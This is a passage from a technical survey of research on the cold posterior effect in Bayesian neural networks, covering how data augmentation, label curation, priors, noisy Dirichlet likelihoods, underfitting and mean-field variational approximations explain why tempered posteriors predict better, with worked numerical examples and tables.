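Izmailov and colleagues also tested their image networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and changes of contrast, at five intensities. In most cases the average of 720 networks was less accurate than one SGD network, although they had expected averaging to help. Its probabilities were usually more reliable than the SGD network's but less reliable than a deep ensemble's.

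They reproduced the problem with a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. All methods did about equally well on clean digits. With strong random noise added to the test images, the SGD network was still right nearly 60% of the time, while a single network sampled from the posterior was right only about 20% of the time. They attribute this to posterior samples fitting the training data less closely than SGD solutions do, which makes each sample worse. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Sampling at $T = 0.001$ removed the gap, but changing the width of the prior at $T = 1$ did not.

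So a low temperature can help even without augmentation, if the test data differ from the training data. The MNIST result is direct evidence for this. The team expected a low temperature to help on CIFAR-10-C too, but did not test this.

### One label for many copies

A person labels a photograph "cat". The training program then flips and crops the photograph and attaches the same label to each altered copy. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much evidence these copies add, so this has to be decided before the rule can be applied.

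Treating augmented copies of a photograph as independent examples exaggerates the evidence. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, point out that the labels would be independent only if a different person labelled each copy. There is also no natural number of copies. A photograph has infinitely many small rotations, and counting them all would leave the prior with no influence. But the copies do add information, because they carry the modeller's knowledge that a mirrored cat is still a cat, which a network might not otherwise learn from so few photographs.

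Write $x_1, \dots, x_K$ for the copies of one image and $f(x_k)$ for the network's class scores, or logits. The candidates for the image's log-likelihood are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{independent copies:} \quad & \sum_{k} \log p(y \mid x_k, \theta), \\
\text{average log-likelihood:} \quad & \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p(y \mid x_k, \theta), \\
\text{average probability:} \quad & \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p(y \mid x_k, \theta), \\
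\text{average logits:} \quad & \log \operatorname{softmax}_y\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f(x_k)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Wenzel and colleagues had worked out that standard practice amounts to averaging the log-likelihood over augmented copies, because the sampler uses one random copy at a time. The formula is a result of this procedure and wasn't chosen as a model of the labels.

In the earlier example, a network gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 0.9 on a photograph and 0.4 on its mirror image. The only other class is "dog".

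| Likelihood | "Cat" | "Dog" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Average log-likelihood | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Average probability | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Average logits | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 |

The sum for independent copies is less than 1 because two separate labellers could disagree, which can't happen when a program copies the label. The exponentiated average log-likelihoods also sum to less than 1, so they are not a probability distribution over labels, and the shortfall depends on the weights and the image. Averaging the logits gives the same ratio of "cat" to "dog", but the softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1.

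The formulas also differ in how much weight they give each photograph. Suppose network A gives the correct label probability 0.8 on each of four copies of a photograph, and network B gives it 0.4. All three averages favour A by 2 to 1, as a single copy would. Treating the copies as independent favours A by $2^4$, or 16 to 1. If the four copies are worth two independent examples, the correct ratio is 4 to 1. Tempering the average log-likelihood at $T = 1/2$ gives this ratio, while $T = 1/4$ gives 16 to 1. A posterior can therefore be cold relative to the number of photographs without overcounting the evidence in the copies.

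### A valid likelihood, and still a cold posterior

Nabarro, Aitchison and colleagues tested whether the cold posterior effect comes from the invalid likelihood formula, in which case a likelihood that sums to 1 should remove it. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, averaging either probabilities or logits over eight copies of each image, and kept 300 sampled networks per run.

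In one version, they fixed the eight copies before training. The model then included only those copies, which let them compute the likelihood exactly. In the other version, they drew eight new copies each time. The resulting estimate is slightly too low on average, but in a test of one trained model, the gain from using more than eight copies was small. Checks on the sampler's kinetic temperature showed no sign of faulty sampling.

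Without augmentation, there was little cold-posterior effect. With augmentation, the effect persisted for probabilities averaged over fixed or new augmented copies and for logits averaged over new copies. It was absent only for logits averaged over fixed copies, which gave clearly the worst predictions. Averaging probabilities over new copies at $T = 0.001$ gave the best overall result.

The two valid likelihoods reward different behaviour. Suppose a network is almost certain of "cat" on one copy, with logits of 10 and −10, and leans towards "dog" on the other, with −1 and 1. Averaging the logits gives 4.5 and −4.5, so "cat" gets a probability of more than 99.9%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives it about 56%. Averaging probabilities during training therefore imposes a much heavier penalty on a network whose predictions change between copies.

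Nabarro and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect isn't just an artifact of an invalid likelihood. They suggested that its absence without augmentation is an artifact. Augmentation improves predictions, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and we learn little from how the model without augmentation behaves at $T = 1$. That left data curation or a bad prior as the likely cause.

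The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. As Kapoor and colleagues replied, a likelihood can add up to 1 and still describe the labels badly, because the person who labelled a photograph didn't look at altered copies of it and average the impressions. Averaging probabilities also leaves the weight of each image unchanged, as the example with networks A and B shows. If the posterior gives too little weight to the training labels, correcting the form of the likelihood probably wouldn't fix that.

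### How much the copies are worth

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the right weight in a case simple enough to solve. Someone wants to estimate a mean from $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. For each measurement they make $B$ copies by adding fresh noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. Copies of the same measurement share its original error, so they are correlated. Bachmann and colleagues proved that one can ignore the correlation and still get exactly the correct posterior by tempering the likelihood of all the copies at

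$$T^* = \frac{\sigma_\eta^2 + B\sigma^2}{\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

This temperature lies between 1 and $B$, so their posteriors are hot. They differ from other papers only in that they count every copy as a data point. If each original is counted once, the temperature has to be divided by $B$, which makes it cold.

When both variances are 1 and there are ten copies, $T^*$ is 5.5, or 0.55 in the usual convention. The next table gives the posterior variance of the mean, multiplied by $n$, under a flat prior.

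| Treatment of the data | Variance × $n$ |
|---|---|
| Original measurements, no copies | 1.0 |
| Copies, with their correlation | 1.1 |
| Copies as independent data | 0.2 |
| Copies as independent data, $T = 5.5$ | 1.1 |
| Average log-likelihood over copies | 2.0 |
| Average log-likelihood over copies, $T = 0.55$ | 1.1 |

The average log-likelihood overstates uncertainty because it gives ten noisy copies the weight of one. Ten copies contain more information about the mean than one does, since the added noise partly cancels out. But they never contain more than the original measurement, so in this example the low temperature only corrects a problem that augmentation created. Flipped photographs can add information, because the modeller knows in advance that flipping doesn't change the label.

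For regression with a neural network, Bachmann and colleagues derived the correlation between the errors on two copies:

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\delta)}.$$

Here $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise in the outcome and $\delta$ is the change in the true function from altering the input. If the alteration never changes the function, the correlation is 1 and all the copies count as one. They conjectured that a network should need less cooling the more its predictions stay the same across copies.

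To test this, they built networks with group convolutions, layers designed so that flipping an image or rotating it by 90 degrees has little effect on the final prediction. With only crops and flips as augmentation, an ordinary ResNet-20 and one with these layers had similar best temperatures on CIFAR-10. Adding 90-degree rotations greatly lowered the ordinary network's best temperature but hardly changed that of the network with group convolutions.

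In a second test, they used a smaller network that was almost unaffected by flips and quarter turns, and gave it 150 copies of each image made using only those changes. When they counted each original once, $T = 1$ was nearly as good as the best temperature. When they added random rotations of 10 degrees, which did affect the network, cooling was clearly better again. This is hard to explain by curation alone, because the labellers and their rules were the same throughout.

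The theory is less complete than the experiments. The formula for the correlation concerns the true function, while the experiments vary the network. Bachmann and colleagues showed that, outside the simple case of estimating a mean, no single temperature reproduces the correct likelihood in general, and each image might need its own. They also had to try many temperatures to find the best one. The argument can't justify arbitrarily low temperatures either. The 2020 image experiment used 1,500 passes with a new copy each time, so even fully independent copies would justify a temperature no lower than about 0.0007, yet the posterior still predicted well at 0.0001.

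### Softened labels

Kapoor and colleagues, who included Izmailov and Wilson, approached the same formula from the side of label noise. If there are $K$ possible copies, the sampler's target is

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid x_{i,k}, \theta)^{1/K}.$$

This is a posterior on the enlarged dataset with each label softened by a temperature of $K$. How badly that affects the original photographs depends on how closely the network ties its predictions for them to its predictions for the copies. In an example with a Gaussian process, the copies were moved so far from the originals that the model treated the two as unrelated. The copies then didn't help, and each original kept only $1/K$ of its weight. With ten copies, the curve visibly stopped following the training points.

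If more varied copies of an image are less closely tied to one another, the posterior should need more cooling when training uses them. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With horizontal or vertical flips, which give two versions of each image, log loss was lowest near $T = 1$. With random crops, which give roughly 100 versions with or without flips, it was lowest between $T = 0.01$ and $T = 0.1$. With AugMix, which combines many different distortions, it was lowest at $T = 0.0001$ or below. In a separate comparison, augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures.

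They don't recommend setting $T = 1/K$ as a rule, because it would count the same evidence $K$ times if every augmented copy were identical to the original. They also tried a likelihood that rewards a network for treating each copy like its original, but found it much harder to sample from and no better in practice.

### Replacing the temperature with a noise setting

Even without augmentation, the standard likelihood asks for little confidence. Kapoor and colleagues show this with the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class $c$, which works like a count of earlier observations:

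$$\operatorname{Dir}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_C)(f) \;\propto\; \prod_{c=1}^{C} f_c^{\,\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \text{mean of } f_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

If every count is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Observing a label multiplies the density by the probability of that label, which raises that label's count to 2. In a problem with 100 classes, the average probability of the observed label is then $2/101$, or about 2%. Tempering at $T = 0.01$ adds 100 to the count, instead of adding 1. Their alternative, the noisy Dirichlet model, starts every class at a small count $\alpha$ and still adds 1 for the label.

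| Likelihood | Count, observed class | Count, each other class | Mean confidence in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Tempered, $T = 0.01$ | 101 | 1 | 50.5% |
| Noisy Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 1.01 | 0.01 | 50.5% |

These figures leave out the prior on the weights, which can make a real network more or less confident. The standard likelihood allows confident predictions but favors them only weakly.

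In the noisy Dirichlet model, the label contributes its ordinary probability, so the likelihood adds up to 1. The small counts act as an extra prior that favours networks that are confident about the training images, whichever class they predict. This prior uses the images but not their labels, and it doesn't favour confidence on other inputs. It resembles the curation argument that an unlabelled photograph in a curated dataset probably has an obvious class. A modeller who expects many wrong labels can raise $\alpha$.

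On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood predicted best at $T = 0.001$. The noisy Dirichlet model with $\alpha = 0.000001$ did about equally well at every temperature, including $T = 1$. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced some labels with wrong ones, the best $\alpha$ and the best temperature both changed with the share of wrong labels. Tuning either one gave better accuracy than the standard likelihood at every noise level. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the Dirichlet model clearly beat tempering when many labels were wrong.

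The experiments used a Gaussian approximation of the model because it was much more numerically stable. The approximation turns classification into regression on the logits, so the results don't show how the exact model would behave. Like the temperature, $\alpha$ needs tuning. Its advantage is that it represents an assumption about the labels, which a modeller can defend or dispute before seeing the test results. But the same small $\alpha$ offsets both the softening caused by augmentation and the standard likelihood's underconfidence on clean labels, so its success doesn't show how much each contributes.

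Kapoor and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect in practice largely to augmentation, and think that curation and the prior also act through the amount of label noise a model assumes. They accept that the effect can occur without augmentation, for example after shrinking the training set. Noci and colleagues found this too, and concluded that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary for the effect.

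## 2021 to 2026: priors, approximate inference and underfitting

In 2021 Noci and colleagues showed that curating labels, augmenting images and giving the prior more influence can each produce the cold-posterior effect. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler at six temperatures from 0.001 to 1 and compared the best cross-entropy with that at $T = 1$.

ResNet-20 networks trained without data augmentation on all of CIFAR-10 or SVHN showed no cold posterior effect, since they predicted about as well at $T = 1$ as at any lower temperature. Both datasets have curated labels, so ordinary curation doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect.

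### Simulated labellers and smaller training sets

Noci and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a neural network to get stronger curation. They trained a small network on part of SVHN and used its predicted probabilities to draw $S$ random labels for each remaining image. An image stayed in the dataset only if all $S$ labels agreed. The labelling network was overconfident, so they flattened its probabilities to make disagreement more common.

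Curating only the training images produced no cold-posterior effect. The effect appeared when the test images went through the same selection, as it had in Aitchison's simulations. The published settings list data augmentation as on for these runs, so the runs don't completely isolate curation. But the augmentation setting was the same with and without a curated test set, so augmentation alone can't explain the difference.

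They augmented the data by randomly changing the contrast, brightness and cropping of the SVHN images, and flipping and cropping the CIFAR-10 images. With this augmentation, cooling helped on both datasets.

The third experiment gave the prior more influence by shrinking the training set. Noci and colleagues drew random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 SVHN images, without augmentation, and trained on each for the same number of gradient updates. Cooling helped more with smaller subsets. They found the same on MNIST and the IMDB film reviews.

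On CIFAR-10, however, there was almost no effect even with small subsets. The same network and Gaussian prior needed cooling on one image dataset but not the other, so a prior can evidently be poor for one task and adequate for another.

A small artificial problem tests the prior separately from the other possible causes. The data came from two overlapping Gaussian clusters with variance 1, centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The true log odds between the clusters are $2(x_1 + x_2)$. The network has one layer of 20 hidden units and can represent this linear function exactly. Realizability therefore holds, and the likelihood is correct. The sampler used the whole training set for every gradient, so there was no minibatch noise.

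Cooling still helped, and again helped more with fewer points. With 32 points, the posterior at $T = 0.01$ gave a simpler boundary between the clusters than the one at $T = 1$. Noci and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions. This is compatible with the theorem that $T = 1$ is best for a correct model, because the theorem averages over truths drawn from the prior, and a straight boundary may be unlikely under that prior.

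The same idea could explain why Grünwald and van Ommen needed temperatures above 1. Noci and colleagues think the prior in those regressions favoured simple models, so giving it more influence reduced overfitting. If a network's prior favours complicated functions, giving it less influence should help.

They also revisited Aitchison's experiment with about 50 human labels per image. When they sampled fewer labels from the recorded votes, cooling helped only with five or fewer labels per image, and the best temperature was 1 or higher with ten or more. They then used a single label per image, moved a little of its probability to the other classes, and multiplied the log-likelihood by 50. This also removed the cold posterior effect, without adding human judgements. A stronger likelihood is therefore enough to explain Aitchison's result on these images, even if the extra labels also contributed.

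### Heavier tails and correlated weights

If the Gaussian prior is at fault, a better prior should reduce the need for cooling. Fortuin and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021). They examined the weights of networks trained with SGD, then tried priors with similar features, some with heavy tails and others with correlations between weights.

According to Noci and colleagues' summary, heavy-tailed priors improved the predictions of fully connected networks and reduced the cold-posterior effect. Convolutional networks, which include ResNets, apply the same small filters across an image. In these networks, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less. Correlated priors improved their predictions but did not seem to reduce the effect. So even when a prior improves predictions at $T = 1$, cooling may still improve them further.

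### Why sharpening always improves the training fit

Augmentation, label noise and the prior all affect how closely the posterior follows the training data. To see what the temperature does to this fit, write $\lambda = 1/T$ and $\ell(\theta) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, and temper only the likelihood:

$$p_\lambda(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)\, e^{\lambda \ell(\theta)}}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad Z(\lambda) = \int p(\theta)\, e^{\lambda \ell(\theta)}\, d\theta.$$

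The derivative of $\log Z(\lambda)$ is the average of $\ell$ under $p_\lambda$, which we write as $\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]$. The derivative of $\log p_\lambda(\theta)$ is therefore $\ell(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell]$. Raising $\lambda$ adds probability to weight settings that fit better than average and takes it from those that fit worse. The average fit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[\ell\,(\ell - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell])\big] \;=\; \operatorname{Var}_\lambda(\ell) \;\ge\; 0.$$

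In the earlier example with two candidates, the data favour A by 16 to 1 and the prior favours B by 4 to 1, so A has a posterior probability of 80%. A fits better than B by $\ln 16$, or about 2.77. The variance of the fit is $2.77^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$, or about 1.23. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.01 should therefore improve the average fit by about 0.0123, and direct calculation gives 0.0122.

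The identity needs no assumption about the truth, so it also holds for wrong models. It doesn't fully carry over to a cold posterior, which also sharpens the prior. Suppose the data favour A by only 2 to 1, while the prior still favours B by 4 to 1. The posterior then favours B by 2 to 1, and cooling both the likelihood and the prior moves more probability to B, which fits the data worse.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, connect the training fit to the test results. Their argument involves two losses:

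$$\text{training loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\ell], \qquad \text{test loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_\lambda\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

The training loss is the average of the individual networks' losses, while the test loss is the loss of their averaged prediction on new data. A cold-posterior effect exists if the test loss falls as $\lambda$ rises from 1. The Bayes posterior underfits if some other distribution over the weights has both a lower training loss and a lower test loss.

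The theorem is that the cold posterior effect implies underfitting. If raising $\lambda$ slightly lowers the test loss, the posterior must have changed, so $\ell$ must vary between the networks in it. Because this variance is positive, the training loss falls too. The slightly sharpened posterior therefore has lower training and test loss than the Bayes posterior, which means that the Bayes posterior underfits by definition.

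The proof is short because the definition of the effect already includes the lower test loss, and the lower training loss always follows from the identity. Underfitting is therefore common to the other causes, which include softened labels, assuming too much noise, and a prior that keeps the model from fitting the data. A modeller can't tell from underfitting alone which of them is present.

The theorem rules out some explanations, such as the idea that cooling helps by reducing overfitting to the training set. It also explains why misspecification alone doesn't determine whether warming or cooling the posterior improves predictions. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, the posterior already overfitted, so a sharper likelihood would have made the predictions worse. In practice, one can check whether the sampled networks all fit the training data equally well. If they do, the variance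 formula implies that a small change in the likelihood's temperature will have almost no effect.

### The same posterior from another model

Yijie Zhang's thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, also argues that a tempered posterior is an ordinary Bayes posterior for a different likelihood and prior. Wenzel and colleagues had objected that the powers of the class probabilities don't add up to 1. The sum that is missing from the likelihood can move into the prior. If $c_\lambda(x, \theta) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, \theta)^\lambda$, then

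$$p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^\lambda \;=\; \underbrace{p(\theta)\prod_{i} c_\lambda(x_i, \theta)}_{\text{new prior}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{i} \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^\lambda}{c_\lambda(x_i, \theta)}}_{\text{new likelihood}}.$$

In the example from the 2020 dispute, tempering favoured network A over network B by 3.24 to 1, but the properly normalized likelihood favoured it by only 1.98 to 1. The remaining factor of $0.82/0.5 = 1.64$ comes from the new prior.

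This prior depends on the training images but not on their labels, and it favours networks that make confident predictions on those images. At $T = 1/10$ with ten classes, the prior's factor for an image is 1 if the network assigns probability 1 to some class, and $10 \times 0.1^{10}$, or one in a billion, if it assigns equal probability to all classes. A modeller could reasonably hold this kind of belief about curated photographs, so the construction is more informative than the general fact that any posterior can be obtained by changing the prior.

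But a modeller who adopts the new likelihood should also use it to predict. At $T = 0.01$, a network whose original probabilities are 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog" would then predict "cat" with a probability of about 98%. Researchers who cool a posterior usually infer the weights with the new likelihood but predict with the original one, which keeps the probability at 51%. Calling the posterior Bayesian therefore doesn't justify the whole procedure.

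How researchers choose the temperature also matters. If they pick the value with the best test score and then derive the matching prior, they have chosen the prior after seeing the result it is supposed to explain. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) instead selects the temperature by maximizing a likelihood function, usually while the sampler is warming up and without drawing extra posterior samples. This treats $T$ like an unknown noise level that the data can help to estimate. The estimate may work well, but it doesn't explain why $T$ differs from 1.

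### A prior on confidence

Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tried to get the benefits of cooling from an explicit prior. They first tested whether rescaling the Gaussian prior on the weights was enough. Networks drawn from a wider prior make more confident predictions, but after training on CIFAR-10 at $T = 1$, the posterior had low confidence on the training images at every prior scale they tried. At low temperatures, the posterior could still reach 99% confidence under a prior whose draws had confidence close to 10%, the minimum possible. Changing the prior's scale, which was at issue in the 2020 dispute, isn't enough on its own to fix the low confidence at $T = 1$.

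Marek and colleagues examined the Dirichlet prior that Kapoor and colleagues had used to express low label noise. This prior acts on the class probabilities $f_1, \dots, f_C$ for each training image and grows without limit as any of them approaches zero. Its total probability over the infinite space of weights is infinite, so it doesn't give a valid posterior. Kapoor and colleagues' Gaussian approximation avoided this problem, but Marek and colleagues showed that it also changes the likelihood. When they tested the altered prior and the altered likelihood separately, neither matched the cold posterior.

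Their own version, DirClip, stops the density from growing once a log-probability falls below a chosen limit $v$, such as −10:

$$\log p(f) = (\alpha - 1)\sum_{c=1}^{C} \max(\log f_c,\, v) + \text{constant}.$$

The prior is uniform when $\alpha = 1$ and favours small probabilities for some classes when $\alpha$ is smaller. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, reducing $\alpha$ raised accuracy from 88% to 99% on the training images and from 89% to almost 94% on the test images. These results nearly match those of a cold posterior, but use the ordinary likelihood at $T = 1$. One would also expect accuracy to improve on both sets from the underfitting theorem.

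However, DirClip is difficult to sample. When $\alpha$ was below 0.8, networks that started from random weights dropped to chance accuracy (10%). The prior doesn't depend on the label, so it pushes a prediction towards whichever class already has the highest probability, even if that class is wrong. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly. Because the sampler needed such a start, it is doubtful that it explored the whole posterior. DirClip can also give a poor test log loss if the average includes only a few networks.

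It doesn't reward confidence directly, either. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and three classes, a prediction split almost evenly between two classes, with practically nothing on the third, can have about 300 times the density of a prediction that puts 99% on one class. Marek and colleagues therefore designed another prior that depends only on the largest class probability:

$$p(f) \;\propto\; \big(\max_c f_c\big)^{1/T - 1}.$$

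If the model gives the correct label the highest probability, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives $f_y^{1/T}$, the tempered likelihood. If it gives a wrong label the highest probability, the two can differ greatly. At $T = 1/10$, a prediction of 10% for the correct label and 90% for a wrong one contributes $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.04, under the new prior, compared with $0.1^{10}$ under the tempered likelihood. The new prior therefore leaves many confident but wrong solutions where a sampler can get stuck, and Marek and colleagues found it practically impossible to sample. They still recommend cold posteriors in practice because cold posteriors are much easier to sample.

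These experiments show that a confident prior can provide most of the benefit of a low temperature. Like Kapoor and colleagues' results, they don't identify what originally caused the cold posterior effect, because the networks were again trained on augmented images.

### Learning from rewards

A cold-posterior effect also occurs without human labels or augmented images. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied it in Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. The program adjusts each estimate using the temporal-difference error, which is the reward it receives plus its estimate for the next state, minus the original estimate. In the Bayesian version, the program repeatedly draws a network from the posterior and acts on its estimates for a while. Uncertainty makes the program try different actions, so an artificially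 narrow posterior should make it explore too little.

They tuned the program's settings for $T = 1$ on a small version of the video game Breakout, then compared temperatures from 0 to 1 over 50 runs. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout, where the settings had been tuned for $T = 1$. At $T = 0$ the sampler becomes an ordinary search for the most probable weights, run on ten networks in parallel. This search also did better than the Bayes posterior on Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration.

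The weights of ordinary Q-learning networks trained on 18 tasks had heavier tails than a Gaussian and were much closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and allows more large weights. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation improved the scores at $T = 1$. A prior fitted to the weights of each layer improved them further and almost closed the gap to $T = 0$ in three of the four test games. The priors made little difference at $T = 0$. The fitted prior helped on games that were not used to fit it, which is good evidence that the Gaussian prior contributed to the effect.

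The likelihood was wrong too. Bayesian Q-learning usually assumes Gaussian errors, and some recent work assumes logistic ones. Tests on 8,192 errors per task rejected both assumptions on all 19 tasks. With that many observations, even a small deviation can lead to rejection, but the shape of the error distribution also varied visibly between tasks, so no single standard distribution would fit them all.

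Van der Vaart and colleagues also tried a more realistic likelihood, which they fitted to the errors of an already trained program for each game. A new learner wouldn't have this information. With this likelihood and the fitted prior, $T = 1$ did better than $T = 0$ in three games, so the cold-posterior effect disappeared there, but in the fourth the program learned nothing. All the scores were much lower than with the fitted prior alone, so the effect's disappearance isn't by itself a sign of a better model. The realistic likelihood had a sharp peak, which made training unstable when early errors were large.

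### A correct model with a poor approximation

If the model causes the cold posterior effect, cooling improves predictions by moving them away from those of the exact posterior at $T = 1$. Adlam and colleagues' Gaussian process regression was a clear case of this. If the approximation causes the effect, cooling can help by bringing the predictions closer to the exact ones. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example.

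Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior by treating the weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues show that its predictions can be too uncertain on inputs like the training data. They prove this for linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood, so misspecification is not the cause. People usually expect the opposite, because the approximation ignores combinations of weights that can change together without hurting the fit.

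Suppose the prior variance of each weight is $1/\kappa$, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs. The exact posterior covariance $\Sigma$ and the mean-field variances $S_{jj}$ are

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \kappa I, \qquad S_{jj} = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

Both posteriors have the same mean. For an input $x$, the variance of the predicted mean outcome is $x^\top \Sigma x$ or $x^\top S x$. Since $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}S$ have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), the average difference on the training inputs works out to

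$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top (S - \Sigma)\, x_i \;=\; \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \operatorname{tr}S\big) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The right side is never negative because the mean-field variance of a weight is never larger than its exact variance. The more variance the approximation removes from the weights, the more it adds to the predictions on the training inputs.

In a numerical example, all training inputs lie along the diagonal, where every input feature has the same value. The prior variance is 1, and the data reduce the exact variance to 0.01 along the diagonal. The data don't constrain the other directions, so the exact variance there stays at 1. The mean-field variance is the same in every direction.

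| Weights | Exact variance, along the data | Exact variance, other directions | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it along the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.011 |

With two weights, the mean-field approximation doubles the variance along the data but makes it about 50 times too small in the other direction. With 1,024 weights, it gives almost the same uncertainty as having no data. Cooling both the likelihood and the prior multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$ without changing the mean, so it can correct the variance along the data. Tempering only the likelihood would also shift the mean.

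The same correction makes the uncertainty too small in the other directions. In the bottom row, cooling reduces the variance there from 0.91 to 0.01, although the exact value is 1. A temperature chosen for its score on familiar inputs can therefore remove the high uncertainty that would warn a user about unfamiliar ones.

Odgers and colleagues checked the pattern on real regression data with 500 fixed curves as inputs to the linear model, which let them calculate the exact posterior. The temperature that gave the closest match to it was below 1 on ordinary test data under every measure they tried. On test data unlike the training set, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. They trained two networks on the same simple curve, and the one with layers of 512 units had much wider uncertainty bands around the data than the one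 with layers of 16. They had no exact posterior for these networks, so they couldn't measure how much of the extra width was error.

This mechanism may explain some of the low KL weights in the variational papers that Wenzel and colleagues listed, because many variational methods treat network weights as independent. It can't explain the ResNet-20 and CNN-LSTM results, which came from a sampler that makes no such assumption.

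### Wide networks that ignore the data

In linear regression the mean-field approximation at least keeps the correct mean. A network with a hidden layer can lose that as well, because the approximation acts on weights that multiply one another. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, studied the simplest such network, with one hidden layer of $M$ units and no nonlinearity:

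$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m\, a_m^\top x.$$

The prior is Gaussian, scaled so that the variance of the output doesn't depend on $M$. As $M$ grows, the exact posterior approaches a known Gaussian process, but the best mean-field approximation at $T = 1$ approaches the prior, so in the limit its predictions don't depend on the data. Coker and colleagues had proved this in 2022 for a broader family of networks.

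This happens because the variational objective penalizes changes to the network's average function more heavily as the width $M$ grows. A change of size $\lVert w \rVert$ incurs a penalty of at least $T\sqrt{dM}\,\lVert w \rVert$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The possible gain in fit is also proportional to $\lVert w \rVert$ but doesn't grow with $M$, so in a wide enough network the penalty at $T = 1$ always exceeds the gain. Lowering $T$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ cancels the penalty's growth and restores the balance for the mean.

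The variance changes only at a much lower temperature, once $T$ falls in proportion to $1/M$, because it comes from all $M$ units and the data's influence on each unit's variance depends on $1/(MT)$. By then the mean has moved past the exact answer and reached the least-squares fit, which ignores the prior. Zhang and Randrianarisoa illustrate this with 40 data points and two inputs. The table gives the limits for one test input.

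| Temperature as the width $M$ grows | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, constant chosen to match the mean | 1.026 | 0.50 |
| Between the two rates | 2.051 | 0.50 |
| Proportional to $1/M$, constant chosen to match the variance | 2.051 | 0.25 |
| Falling faster than $1/M$ | 2.051 | 0 |
| Exact posterior at $T = 1$ | 1.026 | 0.25 |

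They prove that no schedule of the form $T = \tau/M^c$, with fixed positive numbers $\tau$ and $c$, gets both columns right. Several earlier papers had recommended temperatures proportional to $1/M$. In this network, such temperatures can at best recover the variance, and the mean then fits the training data too closely.

The proof covers only linear networks with a tempered likelihood, and it assumes that training finds the best mean-field approximation. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether nonlinear or deeper networks behave the same way, and whether cooling the prior along with the likelihood would work better.

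## 2021 to 2026: how far disagreement among networks measures their ignorance

In the earlier example of a fair coin, a learner that considers only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 for heads usually becomes almost certain of one of them. If it settles on 0.8, its posterior disagreement is close to zero, but it loses 1.32 bits per toss on average, while the best possible forecast loses 1 bit. Lahlou and colleagues call this avoidable loss of 0.32 bits the excess risk and propose it as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

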